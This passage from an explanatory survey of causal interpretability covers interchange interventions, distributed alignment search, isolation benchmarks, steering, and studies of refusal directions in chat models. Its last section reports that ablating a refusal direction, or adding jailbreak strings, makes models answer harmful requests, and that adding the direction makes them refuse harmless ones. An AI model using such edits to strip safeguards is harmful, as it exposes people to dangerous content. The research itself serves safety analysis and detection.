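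For each intermediate step of the algorithm and each candidate location, they ran the interchange intervention on all one million ordered pairs of 1,000 examples. They then searched for the largest set of examples within which every replacement gave the predicted output. For almost every step, this set included a substantial part of the 1,000 examples for BERT, but was much smaller for the LSTM. BERT therefore seems to have learned something like the algorithm, though only for some inputs.

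The researchers also trained probes, which could detect the relation between the two sentences' object phrases (such as "bread" and "bread") at nearly all the locations they tried. But using interchange interventions, they found only a few locations where this information affected the answer in the predicted way. The best was in BERT's fourth layer.

### Distributed alignment search

In 2021 the researchers looked for variables in whole groups of neurons. A network may instead spread one variable over many neurons, each of which also helps to encode others. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small example. A network receives two inputs, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and should report whether both are 1. Its two neurons compute

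*h*₁ = 0.94*p* − 0.34*q* and *h*₂ = 0.34*p* + 0.94*q*,

and it answers "true" if *h*₁ + *h*₂ is above 1.8. It is always right.

Suppose the hypothesis is that the first neuron, *h*₁, stores *p*. The base input is (0, 1), with activations (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is (1, 1), with activations (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's *p* with the source's makes both inputs 1, so the answer should be "true". But replacing the base's *h*₁ with the source's gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold of 1.8, so the answer is "false" and the hypothesis fails.

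The network does store *p*, but along a direction between the neurons' axes. Rotating the activations by 20 degrees gives new coordinates, 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ and −0.34*h*₁ + 0.94*h*₂, which equal *p* and *q*. On the base prompt, these coordinates are (0, 1). Replacing the first coordinate with its value on the source prompt gives (1, 1), and rotating back gives (0.60, 1.28). The sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true", as predicted.

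In general, the replacement is

*h*′ = *R*⁻¹[(*I* − *D*)*R h*(base) + *D R h*(source)],

where *R* is the rotation, *I* is the identity matrix and *D* is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to replace and zeros for the others. If there is only one such coordinate, this is the replacement along a single direction from the first section.

Nobody knows the right rotation for a real network in advance, so distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by gradient descent. DAS starts from an arbitrary rotation, runs interchange interventions on many pairs of prompts, and measures how far the network's outputs are from the algorithm's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation to reduce the error and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed.

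Because DAS optimises the same quantity that the test measures, it can find subspaces that fit by chance. Geiger and colleagues ran it on networks with random weights. It failed in small networks, but IIA rose once the layers had far more neurons than the 16 numbers in the input. Restricting the search to rotations limits this problem, whereas a flexible enough alignment map can make almost any algorithm fit.

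### Equality and entailment

The first experiment with DAS used a puzzle from research on reasoning in children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, and A, B, C, C is false. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results.

In a small network that had learned the task perfectly, DAS found the two intermediate results in the first layer with an IIA of 1.00. Searching through groups of neurons reached at most 0.60, and the groups closest to the DAS solution scored 0.73. An alternative algorithm, in which the intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, scored 0.52 in that layer, about chance. In the third layer, the hypothesis that had scored 1.00 fell to 0.50, presumably because the network had already combined the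 two results.

Geiger and colleagues then checked for the same ambiguity as in the addition example, where *L* might hold *a* and *b* instead of their sum. They trained a second rotation inside the subspace for the first pair to see whether part of that subspace encoded the first object's identity. The IIA was 0.51, so the subspace appears to store only whether the objects match.

In a second experiment, BERT read pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second. Negation reverses the answer. DAS again found a perfect fit, in the ninth layer, for an algorithm with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word implies the second. However, the second variable's subspace split almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. BERT had apparently stored the two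 words there and compared them in later layers, so the perfect IIA was misleading evidence that the subspace encoded entailment.

These scores were measured on the training data and are the best of three runs. This matters more for searches in large models than for the small network, where the wrong hypotheses failed under the same conditions.

### Prices in Alpaca

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to Alpaca, a chatbot from Stanford with 7 billion parameters. The researchers told the model to say yes only if an item's price fell within a given range, for instance between $1.30 and $8.55. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers used Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many coordinates to replace.

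The study compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so correct answers could not distinguish between them. As a baseline, it replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

| Hypothesised intermediate variable | Best IIA | Random rotation (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Two variables, one for each limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
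| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The first two hypotheses are clearly better. They are compatible, since the second adds a variable to the first. Their lead is larger than the difference in raw scores, because the other two have higher baselines. IIA can exceed the model's own accuracy because a replacement sometimes corrects an error.

Results on new prompts are the best evidence that the search found more than chance patterns. Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on the range from $2.51 to $5.51. The best IIA was 0.94 on the training range and 0.95 on the test range. It fell slightly, to 0.83, when they either put irrelevant text before the instruction or asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

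An untrained model of the same size did not pass any such test. Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 0.69 on this model, compared with 0.66 for always giving the most common answer. Some of the subspaces made "yes" or "no" more likely without distinguishing between them. The IIA dropped to zero on new prompts.

Wu and colleagues caution that a perfect IIA would show that the algorithm is a correct description of the network, but perhaps not the only one. They also note that a low IIA doesn't show that the variable is absent, because the network could encode it in a way that no rotation can isolate.

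### Partial success and more recent work

Intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* whether an algorithm with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or completely misleading. They return to the addition of three numbers, this time with a version of GPT-2 that they trained to do it perfectly.

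Up to layer 4 of 12, DAS could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11 it could locate only the final total. In between, the hypothesis that the model had added the first two numbers fitted better than the same hypothesis for any other pair, but no partial sum fitted perfectly. The model therefore does not simply add *a* and *b* first and then *c*. At any one of these middle layers, it seems to be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

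Pîslar and colleagues therefore combine several algorithms and assign each input to one of them. If no other algorithm fits an input, they assign it to a trivial one that computes the answer in one step. This trivial algorithm always fits but explains nothing. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. Researchers can then choose between a strong hypothesis with some errors and a weaker one with fewer.

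They also trained GPT-2 to evaluate logical expressions, a task with only 64 possible inputs. When they required a perfect IIA, single algorithms explained half of the inputs or fewer, while one combination explained 75% and another 88%. Some of this gain is automatic, because the procedure assigns inputs according to how well each algorithm did on them, so adding an algorithm cannot reduce the number of inputs explained. A stricter test would be to predict in advance which algorithm applies to a new input.

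Researchers continue to use DAS on newer models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) concludes that Llama, Meta's family of open models, uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as months. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) uses DAS to study how models choose the right pronoun.

The method does not always find the variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) looked for the carry digit in four-digit arithmetic at two stages of a model's training. The researchers chose pairs of problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. On new problems, the best subspaces produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time at one stage and 12.5% at the other. Scores on the problems used to select the subspaces were also low, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so overfitting is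 not the main explanation. The model may not use a separate carry variable, or it may keep one elsewhere or in another form.

A more basic limitation is that the researcher must propose a complete algorithm before studying the model, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out. This is feasible for arithmetic, but nobody has a complete algorithm for deciding which requests to refuse. Studies of refusal usually test only the simpler claim of mediation described in the first section. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that mediation analysis is the special case of causal abstraction in which the algorithm is a chain of three variables.

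### Why the replacement values come from real prompts

Interchange interventions use activations from a real prompt because the hypothesis specifies what those activations mean. If *L* stores the intermediate sum, its activations on (4, 5, 6) must stand for 9, and the algorithm predicts what the network should output when they are written into a run on another prompt. An experimenter could write in arbitrary numbers instead, but they would stand for no particular sum, so there would be no prediction to test.

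Later layers are also more likely to be able to process real values normally. This is not guaranteed, because an interchange intervention usually replaces only part of the activations and can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

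Grant and colleagues found such deviations in practice too, including in interventions on Alpaca. Many are harmless because they do not affect what the later layers compute. Others could produce the predicted output through a pathway that the network does not normally use. *Parasite Features* (2026) examines this kind of false positive.

### Comparison with ablation and steering

Ablation shows whether a network depends on a variable, but not what the variable represents. If deleting the activations at *L* makes the addition network give wrong answers, the network depends on *L*, but *L* could hold *a*, *b*, their sum or something else that the later layers use.

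An interchange intervention can also miss variables that matter. *Many Are My Names* (2026) notes that when several features carry the same information, deleting one may have little effect because the others remain. The paper uses steering instead, since adding a strong signal works even if there are several copies. Replacing a single copy has the same weakness as deleting it, so an interchange intervention that has little effect is weak evidence that the variable plays no role.

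The disadvantage of steering is that it may work through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) demonstrate the difference with two experiments in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

In the first, they trained a language model to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations but left the written text unchanged. If the model uses the internal bit, it should apply the next move to the flipped value. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% when they edited a random subspace of the same size. When they changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the edit merely favoured one answer.

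The second experiment used steering vectors for two tasks: converting verbs to the past tense in Qwen, a model from Alibaba, and translating English into Spanish in Llama. The base prompts contained examples with scrambled answers, and the source prompts contained the same examples with correct ones. Replacing the final token's activations from one layer onwards made both models give the right answer on all 64 test prompts. Shih and colleagues used the resulting shift in the models' preference for the right answer as their yardstick:

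- Replacing the activations at only the first of these layers produced less than 2% of the shift.
- The steering vectors, added at that same layer, produced 54% of it in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But they were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations.
- Shortened to that natural length, they too produced less than 2%.

The steering vectors therefore did not work by recreating the activations the model has when it performs the task. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the one for the task.

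Interchange interventions lose some of their advantage when the behaviour has only two outcomes. In the addition task, a crude edit is unlikely to produce exactly 12. But if the prediction is that the model will refuse, any edit that pushes it hard enough towards refusal will pass. Also testing the reverse replacement, from harmless prompts into harmful ones, rules out an edit that causes refusal regardless of the source. It does not rule out a variable that carries several concepts. That requires an isolation test, which checks whether behaviour that depends on the other concepts stays the same.

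## Isolation tests for language models

An isolation test is an interchange intervention in which the experimenter also records behaviour that should stay the same, such as the language or tone of the reply. Like the disentanglement tests on images, it checks whether a variable carries only one concept, but it changes the variable instead of the input.

### Two tests for two links

| | Disentanglement test | Interchange test with isolation |
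|---|---|---|
| What the experimenter changes | A factor of the input, such as the tone of a request | An internal variable, which gets its value from a source prompt |
| What the experimenter observes | The internal variable | The model's output |
| What stays fixed | The variable's own factor, such as harm | The base prompt and the rest of the activations at that location |
| What counts as passing | The variable does not move | Behaviour tied to the target concept follows the source prompt, and all other behaviour follows the base prompt |
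| Link tested | From concept to variable | From variable to behaviour |

The claim that a model refuses because a variable tracks harm requires two links, one from harm to the variable and one from the variable to refusal. Interchange interventions test the second link, but they also provide some evidence about the first because the replacement value comes from a real prompt. If a value from a harmful prompt makes the model refuse a harmless one, the variable must have differed between the two prompts. But any other difference between the prompts could have caused this, so the result depends heavily on the choice of source prompts.

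### Harm and tone again

The feature *Z* = harm + 0.5 tone from the section on images shows why. It is 0 for a harmless informal request, 0.5 for a harmless formal one, 1 for a harmful informal one and 1.5 for a harmful formal one. If the model refuses when *Z* is above 0.75 and replies formally when *Z* is 0.5 or 1.5, it refuses all the harmful requests and no others, and always matches the user's tone.

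Suppose an experimenter believes that *Z* represents only whether a request is harmful. They take a harmless formal request as the base (*Z* = 0.5) and a harmful informal one as the source (*Z* = 1), then replace the base's value of *Z* with the source's. The model refuses, as predicted, but it refuses informally even though the base request was formal.

With random source prompts, refusal always follows the source. The Cause score is the share of replacements after which the target behaviour takes the source's value, so here it is 1.0. The style of the reply stays the same only if the two prompts happen to have the same tone. Half the pairs do, so isolation is 0.5.

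If the experimenter uses only sources with the same tone as the base, the prompts differ only in harm. This is a sensible way to measure the effect of harm, but the replacement can no longer change the tone, so isolation rises to 1.0. *Z* is as mixed as before, and the test can't detect it. An isolation test therefore needs sources that differ from the base in the concepts that should *not* carry over.

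Averaging the two scores can also mislead. A variable that influences nothing would get an isolation of 1.0 and a Cause of 0.5, because refusal would agree with the source by chance half the time. Its average would be 0.75, the same as for *Z* with random sources.

*Z* had an interventional robustness score of 0.67 for harm, so this test detected the mixture. But robustness and isolation tests can disagree. If the model computed the tone of its reply without *Z* and used *Z* only for refusal, isolation would be 1.0 even though *Z* still responded to tone. Conversely, a variable equal to harm alone would have a perfect robustness score, but if the model used it both to refuse and to switch to a formal style, replacing its value with values from random sources would give an isolation of only 0.5.

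### Two assumptions that fail

The variable in this last case may not be at fault. If harmful requests make the model more formal, the change of style is an effect of harm. The image tests mostly depend on no factor causing another, but concepts in a language model often do affect one another. Most clearly, judging a request harmful causes refusal, which affects the length and tone of the reply. A correct harm variable would therefore fail a test that required refusal to stay constant. As with the pendulum and its shadow, isolation tests should cover only behaviour that is not downstream of the target concept, and deciding what is downstream requires a causal hypothesis first.

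The image tests also assume a known list of factors. The program that drew dSprites had five, but nobody has such a list for the requests people send to a chatbot. Joshi and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have no true concept labels and can distinguish only concepts that vary separately in the data they observe. If sentiment and topic always change together, no analysis of those data can distinguish them.

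A perfect isolation score therefore covers only the behaviours the experimenter checked. An experimenter who recorded the language of the replies but not their tone would have given *Z* a perfect score.

### RAVEL

Facts about well-known things are easier to test because one can list their attributes and look up the right answers. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) used such facts to build a benchmark for isolation in *RAVEL*. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with between 563 and 3,552 examples of each. Each type has four to six attributes, which for cities are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone.

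To test a proposed variable for continent, the experimenter gives the model the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and replaces the variable with its value on a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The experimenter then makes the same replacement in a prompt about the language spoken in Paris, where the answer should remain French.

For an attribute *A* and a proposed variable *F*, the scores are

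Cause(*A*, *F*) = P[ *M*(*x*; *F* ← *F*(*x*′)) = *A*(*E*′) ]

Iso(*A*, *F*) = average over *A*\* ≠ *A* of P[ *M*(*x*\*; *F* ← *F*(*x*′)) = *A*\*(*E*) ]

Disentangle(*A*, *F*) = ½ [ Cause(*A*, *F*) + Iso(*A*, *F*) ].

*M* is the model's answer after the replacement. The base prompt *x* asks for attribute *A* of entity *E* (Paris), *x*\* asks for another attribute *A*\* of the same entity, and the source prompt *x*′ mentions entity *E*′ (Tokyo).

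Huang and colleagues tested Llama2-7B, Meta's 2023 model, on 2,800 entities about which it reliably recalled facts. They replaced activations at the last token of the entity's name. One version of the test used entities left out of the methods' training data, and the other used entities from that data in new prompt wordings. The table gives the average Disentangle score in percent.

| Method | What it replaces | New entities | New wordings |
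|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | All activations at the token | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Directions of high variance that predict the attribute | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learned features that predict the attribute | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | The subspace that linear probes rely on | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Binary mask | Neurons selected by intervention | 52.2 | 49.8 |
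| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | A subspace learned by intervention | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task mask | As for the mask, but also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Multi-task DAS | As for DAS, but also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers train it without concept labels, hoping that each feature will represent one concept.

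These scores look less impressive when compared with an intervention that changes nothing, a baseline the table omits. It would leave the model's answers as they were, and about 95% of those were correct. Its Iso score would therefore be about 95% and its Cause score close to zero, giving a Disentangle score of roughly 48%. Full replacement and principal components score lower than that, and the sparse autoencoder and the probe score about the same. Only the methods that learn from interventions score higher, and the masks do so by a small margin.

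Training for isolation involves a trade-off. On unseen cities, multi-task DAS raised Iso from 51% to 90% compared with ordinary DAS, while Cause fell from 73% to 57%, which is a worthwhile trade. On unseen verbs, Iso also rose to 90%, but Cause fell from 52% to 9%. The subspaces found for verbs rarely disturb other attributes because they have almost no effect at all, and their Disentangle score of 49.5% barely reflects this failure.

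No method fully separated certain pairs of attributes. Replacing the variable for a city's country tended to change its language too, and latitude and longitude also changed together. All five methods that trained on attribute labels or interventions had trouble with the same pairs, so the entanglement is probably in the model. The two pairs may be entangled for different reasons. A model can reasonably infer a city's language from its country, in which case the test penalises a correct variable. Latitude is a poor guide to longitude, but both are numbers in the same range, so the model may store them in a similar way.

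Multi-task DAS largely separated continent from the other attributes, even though a country determines its continent. If the model derived the continent from the country, the isolation test would probably have failed. At the layer tested, Llama2-7B therefore seems to hold information about the continent that does not depend on the country variable.

The results also depend on the layer. For the country variable, Cause was fairly high at layer 8 of 32, but Iso was only about 0.5 at that layer and did not reach 0.8 until layer 16. Measuring only Cause would have given an experimenter little reason to prefer the later layer.

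### Later benchmarks

In *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on newer models for three attributes of cities. The answer should change in half of the cases and stay the same in the other half. The score is the share of cases with the right outcome, so an intervention that changes nothing would again score about 50%. Later that year they opened the benchmark to outside teams, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The table shows each method's score at its best layer in Llama-3.1 8B, in percent.

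| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, selected by mask | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons, selected by mask | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a non-linear step in training | 89 | 79 | 79 |

Sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons on this task or on most of the benchmark's other tasks. This is disappointing because sparse autoencoders are meant to separate concepts that neurons mix.

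The gains from the non-linear step are large, but only one team has reported them. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn the variable on its own instead of finding it in the model. A more flexible version of the same method did no better on these attributes, which slightly eases this concern, but Arad and colleagues still ask for further controls.

The benchmark also has a multiple-choice task with a better design for isolation. Mueller and colleagues proposed one variable for the position of the right answer and another for its letter, and used source questions that differed from the base question in both. Replacing the position variable should make the model give the letter that the base question shows at the source's answer position. Replacing the letter variable should make it give the source's answer letter. Each replacement should therefore produce a specific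 new answer, so a variable that has no effect fails the test. In the best layers, DAS produced the predicted answer in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the variable and the model.

RAVEL is now also part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The combined score averaged 0.706 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the Cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019. Since the combined score is the average of Cause and isolation, isolation must have fallen by almost as much as Cause rose from one run to another. The combined score doesn't show this trade-off. Chanin estimates that a difference in Cause between two single runs means little unless it exceeds 0.075.

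*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports similar values, 0.70 for Cause and 0.74 for isolation, for autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. These are well above the 47% to 49% from 2024, but the comparison is not evidence of progress because the language models and autoencoders are different.

Nobody can check RAVEL scores against a model's true features, because RAVEL needs a real language model to intervene on, and the true features of a real model are unknown. Chanin tested several other metrics on artificial activations built from known features and found that some of them fail.

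### Separate features with shared effects

Features that look well separated can still have shared effects. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (*From Isolation to Entanglement*, 2025) generated sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (three values) and domain (science, news, fantasy or other). They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two language models, and first measured disentanglement without intervening.

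The features did well by these measures. Most of them helped to predict only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over many features, usually about ten. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that steering one feature might fail to change its concept but would rarely change other concepts.

They then picked the feature most correlated with each concept value, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and measured the effects with probes on the model's last layer. Two ratios summarise the results:

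selectivity = effect of the feature on its own concept / sum of its effects on other concepts

independence = effect on a concept of its own feature / sum of the effects on it of other concepts' features.

A selectivity of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the side effects together. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.84 across autoencoders and models, and average independence between 0.23 and 0.76. At the low end, the side effects together were four times as large as the intended effect. A feature that moved all eleven concept values equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14, so even the lowest average is better than no selectivity at all. A few features scored much higher than average, up to 1.29.

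Correlations in the autoencoders' training data don't seem to explain the side effects. When Mueller and colleagues raised the correlation between two of the concept values from 0.1 to 0.9, average selectivity rose in four of six comparisons and fell in two. If the correlations caused the side effects, selectivity should have fallen in most of the comparisons.

Interactions between features don't explain the poor selectivity either. When the researchers steered two features at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Effects can add in this way even when neither feature is selective. Suppose one feature adds 2 to a sentiment score and 1 to a tense score, and another adds 1 to sentiment and 2 to tense. Steering both adds 3 to each score, so the features don't interact, but neither can change one concept alone. Showing that two features occupy separate parts of the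 activation space is therefore not enough to establish isolation.

The results of this experiment may not generalise far. An intervention as strong as five times the highest normal activation could cause side effects that replacement with natural values would not. The sentences are also simple, and the probes measure the last layer's activations, not the text the model writes. Some side effects may also reflect real relations between concepts. Scientific prose is more often passive and neutral than fantasy is, so a model that has learned this should change voice and sentiment when pushed towards science.

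Another possible explanation is that the researchers steered the wrong features. They cite Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who found little overlap between the features that detect a concept in the input and those that control it in the output. In that case, clean separation among the detecting features would not help with steering.

### Detecting a concept and steering by it

RAVEL already showed a sign of this gap. Linear probes read nearly every attribute with 99% or 100% accuracy when entities from their training data appeared in new wordings. But replacing the subspace that such probes rely on gave a Disentangle score of only 50.9%, barely better than making no intervention. Part of the probes' accuracy probably comes from recognising entities seen in training, since they were much less accurate on new entities for most attributes.

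The largest direct comparison is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and had a language model write texts with and without each one. They trained most methods on 144 labelled examples per concept, both to detect the concept and to steer two Gemma-2 models towards it. Prompting needed only a description of the concept. They also tested existing sparse autoencoders, choosing a feature for each concept either by the feature's label or by how well it detected the concept in the examples.

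The detection score is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the concept gets a higher score than a random text without it, so chance is 0.5. For steering, a language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a method can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

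| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe and the difference in means detect the concept equally well, but the difference in means steers more than twice as well. This agrees with Sadeghi and Becker's results on truthfulness and sentiment. The contrast is even clearer in the two autoencoder rows, where choosing the feature that best detects the concept raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

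High detection scores on this benchmark are also weak evidence about the model, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using any activations, reached an AUROC of 0.914.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) came to the same conclusion with other methods and models. Their interventions on activations often made the text less coherent, and prompting did better. For developers who only want to change what a model writes, this is a strong argument against intervening on activations. It matters less for testing a causal hypothesis, because a prompt changes many internal variables at once and so cannot show which one is responsible.

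The fluency and instruction ratings in AxBench are a crude isolation test, since they penalise damage to the rest of the reply. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of which of two conflicting instructions a model obeys, shows what can happen without such ratings. One probe direction scored 0.276 on the automatic measure of success, about twice the baseline of 0.132, but 98.3% of the outputs were repetition loops. The direction that best separated the two cases scored only 0.156. An average of four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, scored 0.530 on a measure that excluded broken text.

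The same direction can sometimes both detect and control a behaviour. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found one such direction for the format of a model's output. For hallucination, however, one direction separated real from invented subjects perfectly, while the direction that changed the model's behaviour separated them with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The angle between the two directions was similar in all four models tested, but it did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered, which had to be tested by intervention.

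## Intervention experiments on refusal

Several research groups have intervened on refusal in open-weight chat models. Most used steering or ablation, and a few recent studies used interchange interventions.

### One direction in thirteen models

The best-known result comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the average difference in activations between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many places in the network. Each difference gave a candidate direction, and they used separate prompts to choose the one that had the most effect on refusal and little effect on anything else.

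Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful instructions. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga, giving the reason that yoga could be dangerous. This doesn't prove that the direction represents danger, because a model that has started to refuse will usually give a reason like this.

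Adding the direction roughly measures the indirect effect defined in the first section, because the request stays harmless while the internal variable moves to a value typical of harmful requests. Removing the direction is not quite the reverse experiment, because ablation sets the variable to zero, and its typical value on harmless requests may not be zero.

The size of the effect varied a lot between models. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 8.5% before the direction was removed and 78% afterwards. With its default system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), Llama-2 70B went from 0% to only 4.4%. Without the system prompt, it gave harmful answers to 62.9% after removal. Llama-2 therefore seems to have some way of avoiding harmful answers that doesn't depend on the direction. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the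 system prompt does not fully explain the difference between the models.

Benchmarks of general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics were used to check for side effects. In the largest model of each family, removing the direction changed these scores by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in all five models. Many of its questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. These benchmarks are useful controls, but they don't cover every possible side effect, such as a change in tone.

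Arditi and colleagues say they don't know what the direction means, and it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. In one experiment, they took 128 harmful requests that Qwen 1.8B refuses and added a string of text that makes it comply. The reading along the direction fell to about the level of harmless requests, while a random string of the same length left it high. The requests were as harmful as before, so the reading followed the model's decision more closely than the harmfulness of the request. The experiment tested only one such string on one model.

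### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

In most prompt sets, the harmful requests are also the ones the model refuses, so a direction for harm and a direction for refusal would look the same. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by collecting harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, for versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

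At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for accepted harmful instructions were close to those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that marks the start of the reply, they were closer to those for other accepted instructions. Similarly, the activations for refused harmless instructions were close to those for other harmless instructions at the first position and closer to those for other refused instructions at the second. Zhao and colleagues therefore took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular.

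Adding either direction made the models refuse harmless instructions, so the refusal rate alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues designed a further test in which a judgement of harm and a push towards refusal should lead to opposite answers. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and otherwise "No". Their slides give these examples:

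| Request in the question | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The bottom right cell is the most informative. Adding the refusal direction makes the model answer that a request for a bomb is harmless, which could not happen if the direction represented harm. The direction seems to make refusal words such as "No" more likely, whatever they mean in context.

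This raises the question of whether the direction represents a decision to decline. A commenter on a LessWrong post about the paper made this point, noting that a real refusal would mean not answering the question. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may work in a shallower way, by directly eliciting refusal words. They expected that if the model could answer in its own words, some replies would decline and others would amount to "No".

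The harmfulness half of the result has only partly replicated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the same kind of test on two newer models. Adding a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But in a second test on the Llama model, with the strength matched to that of a random direction, the harmfulness direction reversed no answers and instead pushed them towards "safe". The causal evidence from this replication therefore comes from Qwen.

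If a judgement of harm normally leads to refusal, removing it should make refusal rarer. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports this effect in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, on 200 jailbreak prompts that the models would normally refuse. The study examined only the first 50 tokens of each reply, so it could have missed later refusals. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suppressing features for harm affected features for refusal later in the network. Both results fit a chain in which harmfulness comes before refusal.

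Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal high. A detector based on the harmfulness signal can therefore catch requests that the model fails to refuse. On harmful prompts that use persuasion, such a detector in Qwen2 was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. *HARC* (2026) builds on this finding by fine-tuning models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions more tightly.

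Harmfulness directions are less useful for controlling refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a harmfulness direction that detected harmful prompts perfectly, but adding it throughout the text made the model refuse 40% of benign prompts as well as 58% of harmful ones. The benign refusals make it a poor safeguard, but they are weak evidence that it doesn't represent harm, because artificially raising a variable that does represent harm should make the model refuse every prompt.

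### Cones and independent directions

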